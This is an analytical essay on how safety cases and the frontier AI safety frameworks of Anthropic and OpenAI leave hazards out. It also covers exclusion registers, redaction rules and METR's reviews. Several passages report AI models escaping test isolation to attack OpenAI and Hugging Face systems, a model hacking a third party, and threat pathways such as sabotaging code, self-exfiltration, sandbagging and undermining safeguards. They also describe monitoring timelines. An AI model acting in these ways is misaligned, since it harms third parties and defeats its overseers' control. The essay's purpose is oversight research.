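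The exclusion is also easy to miss because it appears only in a footnote. The policy's executive summary describes the standard as protection against "non-state attackers", a term that includes an employee who steals the weights for money. The timing made the change look worse, since Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 protections eight days later.

The weights still had some protection after the standard excluded these insiders. In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans to require several people to approve access to the weights and to simulate insider attacks (Anthropic, 2026). In the footnote, the company also commits to further protections as it prepares for higher security levels. But a company can weaken controls outside the standard and still comply with it, because those controls don't have to meet its tests.

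Version 2.2 is no longer in force. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. The new policy requires risk reports that quantify the risk across all of the company's deployed models. Those reports would be a natural place to estimate the risk of insider theft. The summary of the rewrite on Anthropic's website does not mention insiders, so readers have to compare the full texts to find out whether the new policy keeps the exclusion.

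### What to write when a case excludes an attacker

No safety case can cover every attacker, and a railway supplier shouldn't have to defend its equipment against an army. But "cyberattack is out of scope" is too vague to check. A safety case should describe the attackers it excludes by what they can reach and what resources they have, rather than with words such as "sophisticated", which readers will interpret differently.

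The author should also give a specific reason for the exclusion. "The attacker could do equal harm without our system" and "we cannot stop this attacker" are different claims that need different evidence. The second is often true, but it does not reduce the risk, so the author must also name who has agreed to manage that risk, as with any transferred hazard.

An adequate entry for the points controller might read: "This case excludes attackers who have both a key to the equipment room and a maintenance password, because they can disable both circuits. The railway's security department controls the keys and passwords, and accepted this responsibility in March. If such an attack succeeds, signallers can still stop trains by radio. The department will tell the safety team within a day if a key or password goes missing."

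The radio in that entry needs its own check, because the attacker may be able to disable it too if it runs on the same network as the controller.

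## Risks left out of frontier AI safety frameworks and safety cases

AI companies leave out whole kinds of harm as well as kinds of attacker, mainly in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). If a company builds its safety cases around its framework, a hazard missing from the framework may also be missing from the safety cases.

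### Four filters

A company can narrow its framework in four ways. It can study only the risk domains it lists, such as biological weapons. It can set a severity threshold and leave smaller harms to other policies. It can count only the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with other tools. And it can apply its rules only at certain stages of a model's life cycle, such as just before release.

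Suppose criminals use a new chatbot to run investment scams and cheat 400,000 people out of $5,000 each, a total of $2 billion. Any one of three reasons would be enough to leave this hazard out. First, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main framework has a category for fraud. Second, if the framework sets a severity threshold of $1 billion in a single incident, the scams fall below it because each one is a separate incident. Third, the company could argue that criminals ran such scams before chatbots existed.

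### What Anthropic and OpenAI cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is meant to satisfy new laws. The table compares both with version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Risk | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
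|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category | Listed, but the higher tiers describe only chemical and biological threats |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked, with two thresholds | Three tiers |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold | Tracked, with two thresholds | Part of loss of control |
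| AI that escapes control or sabotages work | One threshold | Several research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No threshold | Left to other policies | Listed, but with no tiers |

A company may still address a risk for which its framework sets no threshold. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns, and its regular risk reports may cover more threats than its safety framework lists.

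A listed risk can also be broader than the tests for it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, the company evaluates only AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which could speed up all the other threats. This is a sensible start, but a model could pass these evaluations and still be very good at designing weapons.

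The companies also define severity differently. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but gives no general figure.

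OpenAI judges how much a model helps weapons novices beyond the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because small increases in risk compound. Suppose each new model makes an attack 10% more likely than the last one did. After five models, an attack is 61% more likely, but a company that compares each model only with its predecessor never sees an increase of more than 10%.

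OpenAI and Anthropic both leave some room for comparisons with competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

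### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It now tracks a capability, which means testing for it and preparing safeguards, only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
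- Severe: the harm could reach the threshold of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources, using tools from about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria shortens the list. If a risk had an 80% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of meeting all five.

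Four of the criteria describe the risk, but measurability mostly describes the state of testing, and the lack of a good test does not make a hazard safer. OpenAI partly makes up for this with five research categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. It promises to study these capabilities and improve the tests for them, and it may later start tracking them.

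These categories work somewhat like open entries in a hazard log. They have no thresholds of their own, but some can affect a release. For example, if a model has a high capability in a tracked category and also tends to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI may require safeguards that work despite that tendency.

### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI tested its models' persuasive abilities under the earlier version of its Preparedness Framework. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a research category. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

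OpenAI's explanation is that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It refers to its definition of severe harm but does not go through the five one by one. Here is how they might apply to a large political influence campaign:

| Criterion | Does the campaign meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably. A campaign could persuade people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, for instance. |
| Measurable | Partly. Testers can count changed opinions, but that is a weak guide to a changed election. |
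| Severe | Sometimes. A manipulated election may kill nobody and cause no loss that anyone can put in dollars. |
| Net new | Probably, because a large fall in cost counts. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Unclear. People can correct false beliefs, but officials can rarely rerun an election. |

Ten-minute conversations with a million voters would take about 167,000 hours of staff time, which would cost $2.5 million at $15 an hour. If a model held each conversation for one cent, the campaign would cost $10,000, which a small group could afford.

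The severity criterion is the hardest for persuasion to meet, largely because severity is measured in deaths and dollars. These units work well for a pandemic or a power cut but capture little of the damage to an election, so a framework that uses only them will tend to exclude manipulation however common it becomes.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion by the time of the update. OpenAI also abolished the "low" and "medium" levels in that update, saying they had played no operational part in its work.

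OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where an image or video came from. It has a point about model tests, because a persuasive message may look the same whether a charity or a foreign intelligence agency sends it. Monitoring user accounts for coordinated campaigns may therefore catch more misuse than any pre-release test.

But the monitoring team could still use a persuasion test to estimate how much misuse to expect. If a new model changed twice as many people's minds in the test as the old one did, the team might need more staff before launch. OpenAI's description of its other policies mentions no level of persuasive ability at which the company would delay a model, so OpenAI could learn about a large increase in that ability only after people had begun to exploit it.

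### Why nuclear risk became a research category

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks for different reasons, though it does not doubt their severity. It says that building a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, specialised equipment and fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels the explosion), and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

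The physical barriers are a good reason to worry less about a chatbot's help, because a better chatbot still can't supply plutonium. Secrecy is a weaker reason. It prevents OpenAI from running the tests alone, but a government laboratory could run them, and OpenAI says it will consult US national security officials. In the meantime, OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and checks that they do.

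These reasons apply less well to radiological weapons. A device that scatters radioactive material doesn't need a nuclear explosion, so it requires no fissile material or nuclear bomb design. OpenAI calls nuclear and radiological risks "related but distinct" but doesn't separately explain the barriers to a radiological attack. It plans to prioritize nuclear risks because it thinks they are likely to be much more severe.

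### The case for a narrow framework

A company with 20 evaluators can assign five to each of four domains or one to each of 20, but one person could not both organise laboratory studies of biological risk and keep up with the research. OpenAI says its high severity threshold is similarly meant to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic likewise wants to keep its policy focused on catastrophic risks rather than expand it to cover all of the company's obligations.

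Different harms also call for different methods. If a chatbot flatters its users too much, the company can measure the problem after release and correct it within weeks. The company needs stronger evidence before release that the model won't help start an epidemic, because it couldn't correct an epidemic that way. This is a good reason to ask whether a harm is reversible, as OpenAI's last criterion does.

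Moving a hazard to another policy makes another team responsible for it, just as a condition of use makes a railway responsible for a hazard. That team needs a way to measure the hazard and the power to delay a release, and a usage policy that only forbids customers from causing the harm doesn't provide either.

### What the law puts back

Two sets of rules now limit how far a company can narrow its list of risks. Providers of the most capable models can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code specifies four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

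OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach, and the new document applies the relevant parts of it to the company's legal duties. As a result, manipulation returned to an OpenAI framework 13 months after the company removed persuasion.

The law has put manipulation back on the list of hazards, but most of the analysis is still missing. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. It repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

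The severity threshold changed much more. The new framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be well above that threshold but far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The words "a single incident" still exclude harm that accumulates across many small incidents. A chatbot that gave fatally wrong medical advice once a week would contribute to 52 deaths a year, but no incident would involve more than one. A nuclear analyst can leave risk out of an analysis by splitting one event into many small ones, and in the chatbot's case the harm already occurs as separate small events. A yearly total would include these deaths.

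Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and covers the thresholds from SB 53's legal definition in separate compliance documents. A reader therefore has to read at least two documents to learn everything that either company has promised.

SB 53 also affects what companies are willing to promise in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine makes promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them and keep them vague. A company with two frameworks can put its more ambitious promises in the one it did not write for the regulator.

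Leaving a list of risks open can keep it from becoming too rigid. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which the evaluation group METR hosts on its website, starts with the same four risks and then requires a search for any others specific to the model. A serious search could find the investment scams.

### How the frameworks score

Searches for previously unknown risks seem to be rare. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frontier AI safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to conduct such searches. They tended to work from fixed categories of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

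The twelve companies' total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, so companies could close much of the gap without new research. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

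These grades cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They also admit that scoring involves judgement.

Some of the grades may already be out of date. When Stelling and colleagues published, Anthropic was still using version 2.2 of its policy, in which it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks at acceptable levels. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

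GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making a commitment Anthropic would not keep. It is positive about the new risk reports but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some commitments weakened over time without clear justification.

### Hazards before release

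A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly covers deployments, including some agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It can also cover a model partway through training if forecasts suggest a severe risk. A model with "High" capability needs its full safeguards before deployment, but only a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development.

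This leaves a gap, because the company has to test a model to find out which level it has reached. OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get from a model, so it tests versions that almost never refuse. The model may therefore be most dangerous during the test, before any result can trigger the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls that isolated them. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. A safety case about the released product would have contained no claim about this hazard.

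Outside testers can add another boundary. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the Office of Rep. Lieu's website, reports that a model Meta was developing hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly and gave the model internet access. Meta controlled the model and the tester controlled the network, so each needed to know the other's assumptions.

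OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. For models above a certain capability, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools.

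The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it checks. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore keep going for about an hour after detection, so the isolation has to hold for at least that long.

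On 7 August, OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

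The pause is evidence that a written threshold can affect what a company does during training. The threshold worked for cybersecurity because OpenAI tracks that domain and has a rule for the Critical level. An equally large jump in a model's persuasive ability would not have triggered any rule.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This is better than a single check before launch because each stage has its own hazards.

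Anthropic's risk reports cover all its public models but only some internal ones. An internal model qualifies if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model qualifies. An internal model that was much better at biology but no more autonomous might not appear in a report until its release. Excluding such a model is reasonable if only trustworthy staff can use it and nobody can steal it, which depends on how the company deals with insiders.

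### Arguing that a model is not capable of harm

Developers can turn a framework's thresholds into safety cases. One common kind is an inability argument, which claims that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. In general, an argument of this kind needs several assumptions:

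- The team has identified every important way in which the model could cause the harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at a real attack.
- The testers got the model's best performance, with its refusals removed and good tools attached.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.
- Nobody will make the model much more capable after the test, by training it further or giving it better tools.

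The last assumption is especially doubtful. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do, whereas an inability argument requires an upper bound. Suppose a model completes 10% of the attack tasks, and the developer considers anything below 30% safe. If better tools multiply the success rate by 1.5 every six months, it will reach about 34% after 18 months, even though the model has not changed. The safety case should therefore include a safety margin and a date for repeating the test.

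Feakins and colleagues, whose background is in safety engineering, have broader objections to this kind of work. They found that the cyberattack template supports a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack by citing evidence directly, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The insulin pump's safety case would have the same flaw if it attached a test report to the top claim without explaining why the report was enough.

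They also think AI safety cases focus too much on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its tests. A safety case for a model should similarly cover choices about training data and methods. The Hugging Face incident supports this view, since the hazard arose before there was a product to release.

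Feakins and colleagues' third objection is to leaving out less severe harms. One influential proposal for AI safety cases covers only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues a goal its designers did not intend has the same fault whether it ruins one company or a thousand, so it is odd to call that fault a hazard only in the larger case. A developer that logged the small failures might also learn how to prevent the large one.

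They sketch an alternative argument in Goal Structuring Notation. It covers two hazards, weapons capabilities and a model that hides its real aims, and divides the controls for each among development, deployment and the period after release. The argument is an illustration, and nobody has shown that it would make a real model safer. Its top claim is limited to "catastrophic impact", so it would leave out many of the lesser harms they criticise others for omitting.

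However, Feakins and colleagues' discussion of residual risk suggests a way to handle some of those harms. Training a model on people's ratings can make it refuse dangerous requests more often, but it can also make the model flatter its users. They say the person responsible for the risk may choose to accept the extra flattery. The developer would then record it as a known side effect of the safeguard, and a reviewer could ask how large that effect was.

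## Recording, disclosing and reviewing exclusions

A decision to leave a hazard out is useful to later readers only if they can find it. Suppose the maker of the insulin pump decides not to analyse the danger that the pump's smallest dose is too large for a small child. The decision could end up in any of seven places:

| Place | What it might contain | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Title or scope statement | "Safety case for the adult infusion pump" | Every reader, though few will ask what happens if a child wears it |
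| Definition | "Patient" means a person aged 18 or over | Readers who look up an ordinary word |
| Context element | "Routine use", with a reference to the user's guide | Readers who start at the top of the diagram |
| Assumption list | Doctors prescribe the pump only to adults | Reviewers, who still have to work out what happens if they don't |
| Closed hazard-log entry | "Overdose in children: out of scope" | People who have access to the log and haven't hidden its closed entries |
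| Footnote | "Use by children is not considered" | Careful readers, as with Anthropic's exclusion of insiders |
| Referenced document | A restriction on page 40 of the user's guide | Readers who obtain the right version of the guide |

Only the log entry names the harm, and people outside the company rarely see the log.

### A sample register entry

The maker could instead keep one register of everything it has excluded and refer to it from the other places. An entry for this hazard might look like this:

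| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The smallest dose is too large for a child under 12, whose blood sugar may fall dangerously low |
| Reason for exclusion | The pump is for adults, and another company sells a pump for children |
| Evidence | In January, 20 of the 50,000 registered pumps belonged to children under 12 |
| Risk left out | About 0.2 serious overdoses a year, if each child has a 1 in 100 chance per year |
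| Owner | The maker's head of clinical safety |
| Recipient | Prescribing clinics, which agreed in their supply contracts to check patients' ages |
| Expiry date | 31 January next year |
| Sign that the reason is false | More than 50 registered pumps belong to children under 12, or a child has an overdose |

The fourth row lets someone add up the risk from all the exclusions. When the expiry date passes, the hazard goes back into the safety case unless the owner has renewed the exclusion with fresh evidence. Without that date, a forgotten exclusion would last until someone objected.

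### Rules that make omissions visible

A register contains only what people enter in it, so some regulators also require a fixed set of headings. *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* (Molloy, 2014) lists the sections that the Irish rail regulator requires in a safety case. If a section isn't relevant to the project, the safety case must still include the heading, with a brief explanation of why it doesn't apply. An assessor can then see that an analysis is missing and dispute the reason given.

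Each chapter must also state its own constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats, so a reader who opens the case in the middle still sees the conditions that apply there. The regulator recommends that the hazard record follow the same order as the regulator's lists of railway subsystems, which makes missing items easier to spot. The author must test how equipment behaves both at and beyond its stated environmental limits, and so cannot use a temperature limit to exclude the hazard of cold weather. For example, a signal controller rated down to −20 °C needs evidence that it fails safely at −25 °C.

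Fixed headings can't reveal a hazard that belongs under none of them, and an author can satisfy the rule with an empty explanation such as "not applicable to this project". The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) helps with the second problem. Under this guidance, each assumption should be traceable to its source, and anything asserted without evidence should be self-evident to people who work in the field. "Doctors prescribe this pump only to adults" would not be self-evident, because any pharmacist could name exceptions.

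Under the guidance, a safety case should also describe its known deficiencies, the limits of its validity, and the history of design decisions and trade-offs. That history is useful years later, when the engineers who made an exclusion have left and their successors need to know whether the reason for it still applies.

### From a record to an alarm

In 2015, Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, proposed monitoring such reasons with leading indicators, which are measurements that give warning before an accident. Companies often use general indicators, such as the number of overdue maintenance jobs. Leveson derives them from the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on, since these may be wrong from the start or become false as the system and its surroundings change.

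Leveson combines these checks with ideas from a planning method developed at the research institute RAND. Shaping actions help keep an assumption true, hedging actions limit the harm if it fails, and signposts are events that should make the owner reconsider it. For the pump, the clinics' age check is a shaping action and a low-sugar alarm is a hedging action. If the other company withdrew its children's pump, that would be a signpost.

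In UL 4600, the autonomous vehicle standard, each safety performance indicator ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, and somebody has to investigate and correct the vehicle or the argument.

Suppose the pump's maker counts registered users under 12 every three months and finds 20 in January, 34 in April and 58 in July. The July count is above the threshold of 50, so the owner investigates and learns that the other company stopped selling its children's pump in March.

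The owner reopens the hazard-log entry and asks clinics to stop prescribing the pump to children until further notice. The diagram gains a goal, that the risk of overdose in children is as low as reasonably practicable. Engineers reduce the pump's smallest dose with a software update, and tests suggest that a child's annual risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000. With 300 children using the pump, the maker would expect 0.06 serious overdoses a year. The safety case now covers the hazard with a claim and evidence, so the maker can delete the exclusion.

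At the original risk, there would have been a serious overdose among 58 children about once every 21 months, so the count gave the maker a much earlier warning than waiting for an accident would have. But the count is reliable only if people register the pump honestly. If clinics enter a parent's date of birth to get around the age check, the count will stay low as the danger grows, so the maker should compare it with a second source such as pharmacy records.

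### What Anthropic's risk reports leave out

Anthropic's risk reports contain parts of such a register. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months and must include its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old by the time the next report comes out. However, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if a new model is significantly riskier.

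Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a coverage date of 15 July, so it omits Opus 5, which came out later. Its section on misalignment (AI that acts against its developer's intentions) has separate headings for limitations and for considerations outside its scope. One of the section's main claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating this as a claim is good practice because the company then has to argue that its list of threats is complete, much as Graydon proposed for hazard logs.

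In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doesn't accept that claim. The section examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control. Dealing with those eight is weak evidence about dangers that nobody has thought of. The scenario also excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, although much of the harm in the events leading to the Hugging Face attack was incidental. The assessment covers only present models, including how they might corrupt their successors, and the report's core threats don't include cyberattacks. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own but thinks Anthropic should deal with them anyway.

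The report also discloses that the company is "less confident" in its assessment of an internal model, Model 2, than in previous assessments, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company's most concrete tests no longer register improvements in capability.

Anthropic's August report corrected its February report, which had not considered the company's human feedback platforms as a source of risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors used the platforms to chat with models and rate their answers. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low", up from its original rating of "very low".

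Afterwards, Anthropic used another model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

It's hard to say whether this was an exclusion or an oversight. Somebody had created a setting that switched the filters off for internal use, but the risk assessors apparently didn't know how widely it was used. If the register had included the entry "internal traffic skips the filters", the assessors would have had something to check.

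The obvious indicator, a count of unfiltered conversations from the filters' logs, would have stayed at zero because the same setting also switched off that logging. Comparing the number of conversations the models answered with the number the filters checked would have revealed a gap averaging about 400,000 a day.

### Marking what a company removes

A public report can also have gaps because the company redacts it. Anthropic's policy, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice treat these gaps differently:

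| | Anthropic's policy | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for removing text | Legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but the list is open | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Marking the gap | The company discloses each redaction and aims to justify it briefly | The developer describes the redaction and the reason, as far as that reason allows | No equivalent duty in the rule on publication |
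| Who has the full text | At least 200 employees, and outside reviewers when there is a full review | The developer, which must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office, apart from anything national security law protects |

Under the California rule, the public learns that something is missing, but a regulator doesn't automatically get the full text. Under the EU code, the regulator can read nearly everything, but the public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A better rule would mark omissions in the public version and give the regulator the full text.

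Readers may learn very little from a marked gap. In the contents list of Anthropic's February report, even the title of one appendix is redacted. In August, the company removed its account of an entire incident. It had given one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages and code and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. The model's review rated that incident among the most informative about alignment and concluded that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

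### Whether reviewers can challenge the scope

GovAI points out that risk reports still rely largely on what companies say about themselves. Outside reviewers can reduce that reliance, depending on what they are allowed to read and publish.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. The first condition depends on Anthropic concluding that the model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, so a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold doesn't require a full outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can still request one, but it had not done so for the August report by the time the report came out.

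Anthropic has nevertheless invited several reviews from the evaluation group METR. The terms have varied:

| Review published | Subject | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report, extra private documents and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
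| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

If a company can veto a review, a favourable one is weaker evidence, because readers can't tell how many unfavourable ones the company stopped. For the May review, Anthropic partly solved this by letting METR say publicly that it was working on one, so people could have asked why if no review had appeared. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight" and expect different terms in future.

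Those terms changed that month, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-person team from METR. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

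Anthropic's policy allows reviewers to challenge the report's scope but doesn't require them to. Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how to reduce the risks, but doesn't separately ask whether the list of threats is complete. Reviewers could still raise a missing threat themselves, because they may publish any concern as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

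Dividing the work among reviewers makes it less likely that anyone will notice a missing threat. Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, and someone reviewing the section on automated research has little reason to ask why there is no section on cyberattacks. OpenAI's assessors also each work within an agreed scope. If none of the four agreements covered persuasion, for example, each assessor could do excellent work without anyone questioning the omission. A simple remedy would be to give one reviewer the whole list of threats and the register of exclusions, and ask only what is missing.

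Reviewers can also judge whether a redaction hides something important. Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had removed from a pilot risk report and asked whether the removals were appropriate. For a later report on sabotage, METR (2026) again read the full text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Under the current policy, a full review covers how much the company removed, whether its reasons are good, whether it has balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affects any disagreement.

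### An assumption that METR disputed

In the May review, a reviewer did question an assumption. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of its models automating dangerous research in any field was very low. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

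METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected to two steps in this argument. One was the proxy. METR thought AI research would probably become dangerous before other fields did, but wanted an explicit argument for this, ideally one comparing fields.

The other was the focus on full automation. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enough to be dangerous, but a test for full automation would produce a reassuring result.

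METR also found problems with the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so all 16 reassuring answers could have come from people who thought the chance was 40%. Five employees had first given a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic followed up with them individually. One never directly answered the question, but the report counted that person among those who thought the model fell short.

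METR (2026) thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

Anthropic was expected to correct the survey result, and METR published an updated review that dropped its objection to the count but kept its objections to the proxy and to full automation. Anthropic could fix the count in one sentence, but defending the proxy would have required new research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which followed in July, still limits the evaluations to AI research and doesn't include the comparison METR wanted.

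There was more progress on reporting partial automation. METR had recommended tracking leading indicators of AI progress, and by August Anthropic was reporting how much AI had sped up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

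In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The published reviews don't establish whether METR's earlier criticism led Anthropic to measure the speed-up. They show why access matters, since a reader of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

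### Whether such records work

Nobody has good evidence that registers or outside reviews prevent accidents. Research published in 2020 found that safety case methods had rarely been tested, though many industries depend on them.

Part of the difficulty is that serious accidents are rare. Suppose that keeping a register halves the accident rate, from one per 1,000 years of operation to one per 2,000. To see the difference clearly, researchers might need to follow 1,000 systems with registers and 1,000 without for 50 years. Over those 50,000 years of operation in each group, they would expect 25 accidents with registers and 50 without.

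Researchers could cheaply test whether a register of exclusions helps reviewers. They could write a safety case with ten exclusions, three of them justified by false reasons, and give it to 40 reviewers. Half would also receive a register, while the other half would have to find the exclusions in the documents. If the first group caught many more of the false reasons, that would be fairly good evidence that registers help reviewers, though not that companies act on what reviewers find.

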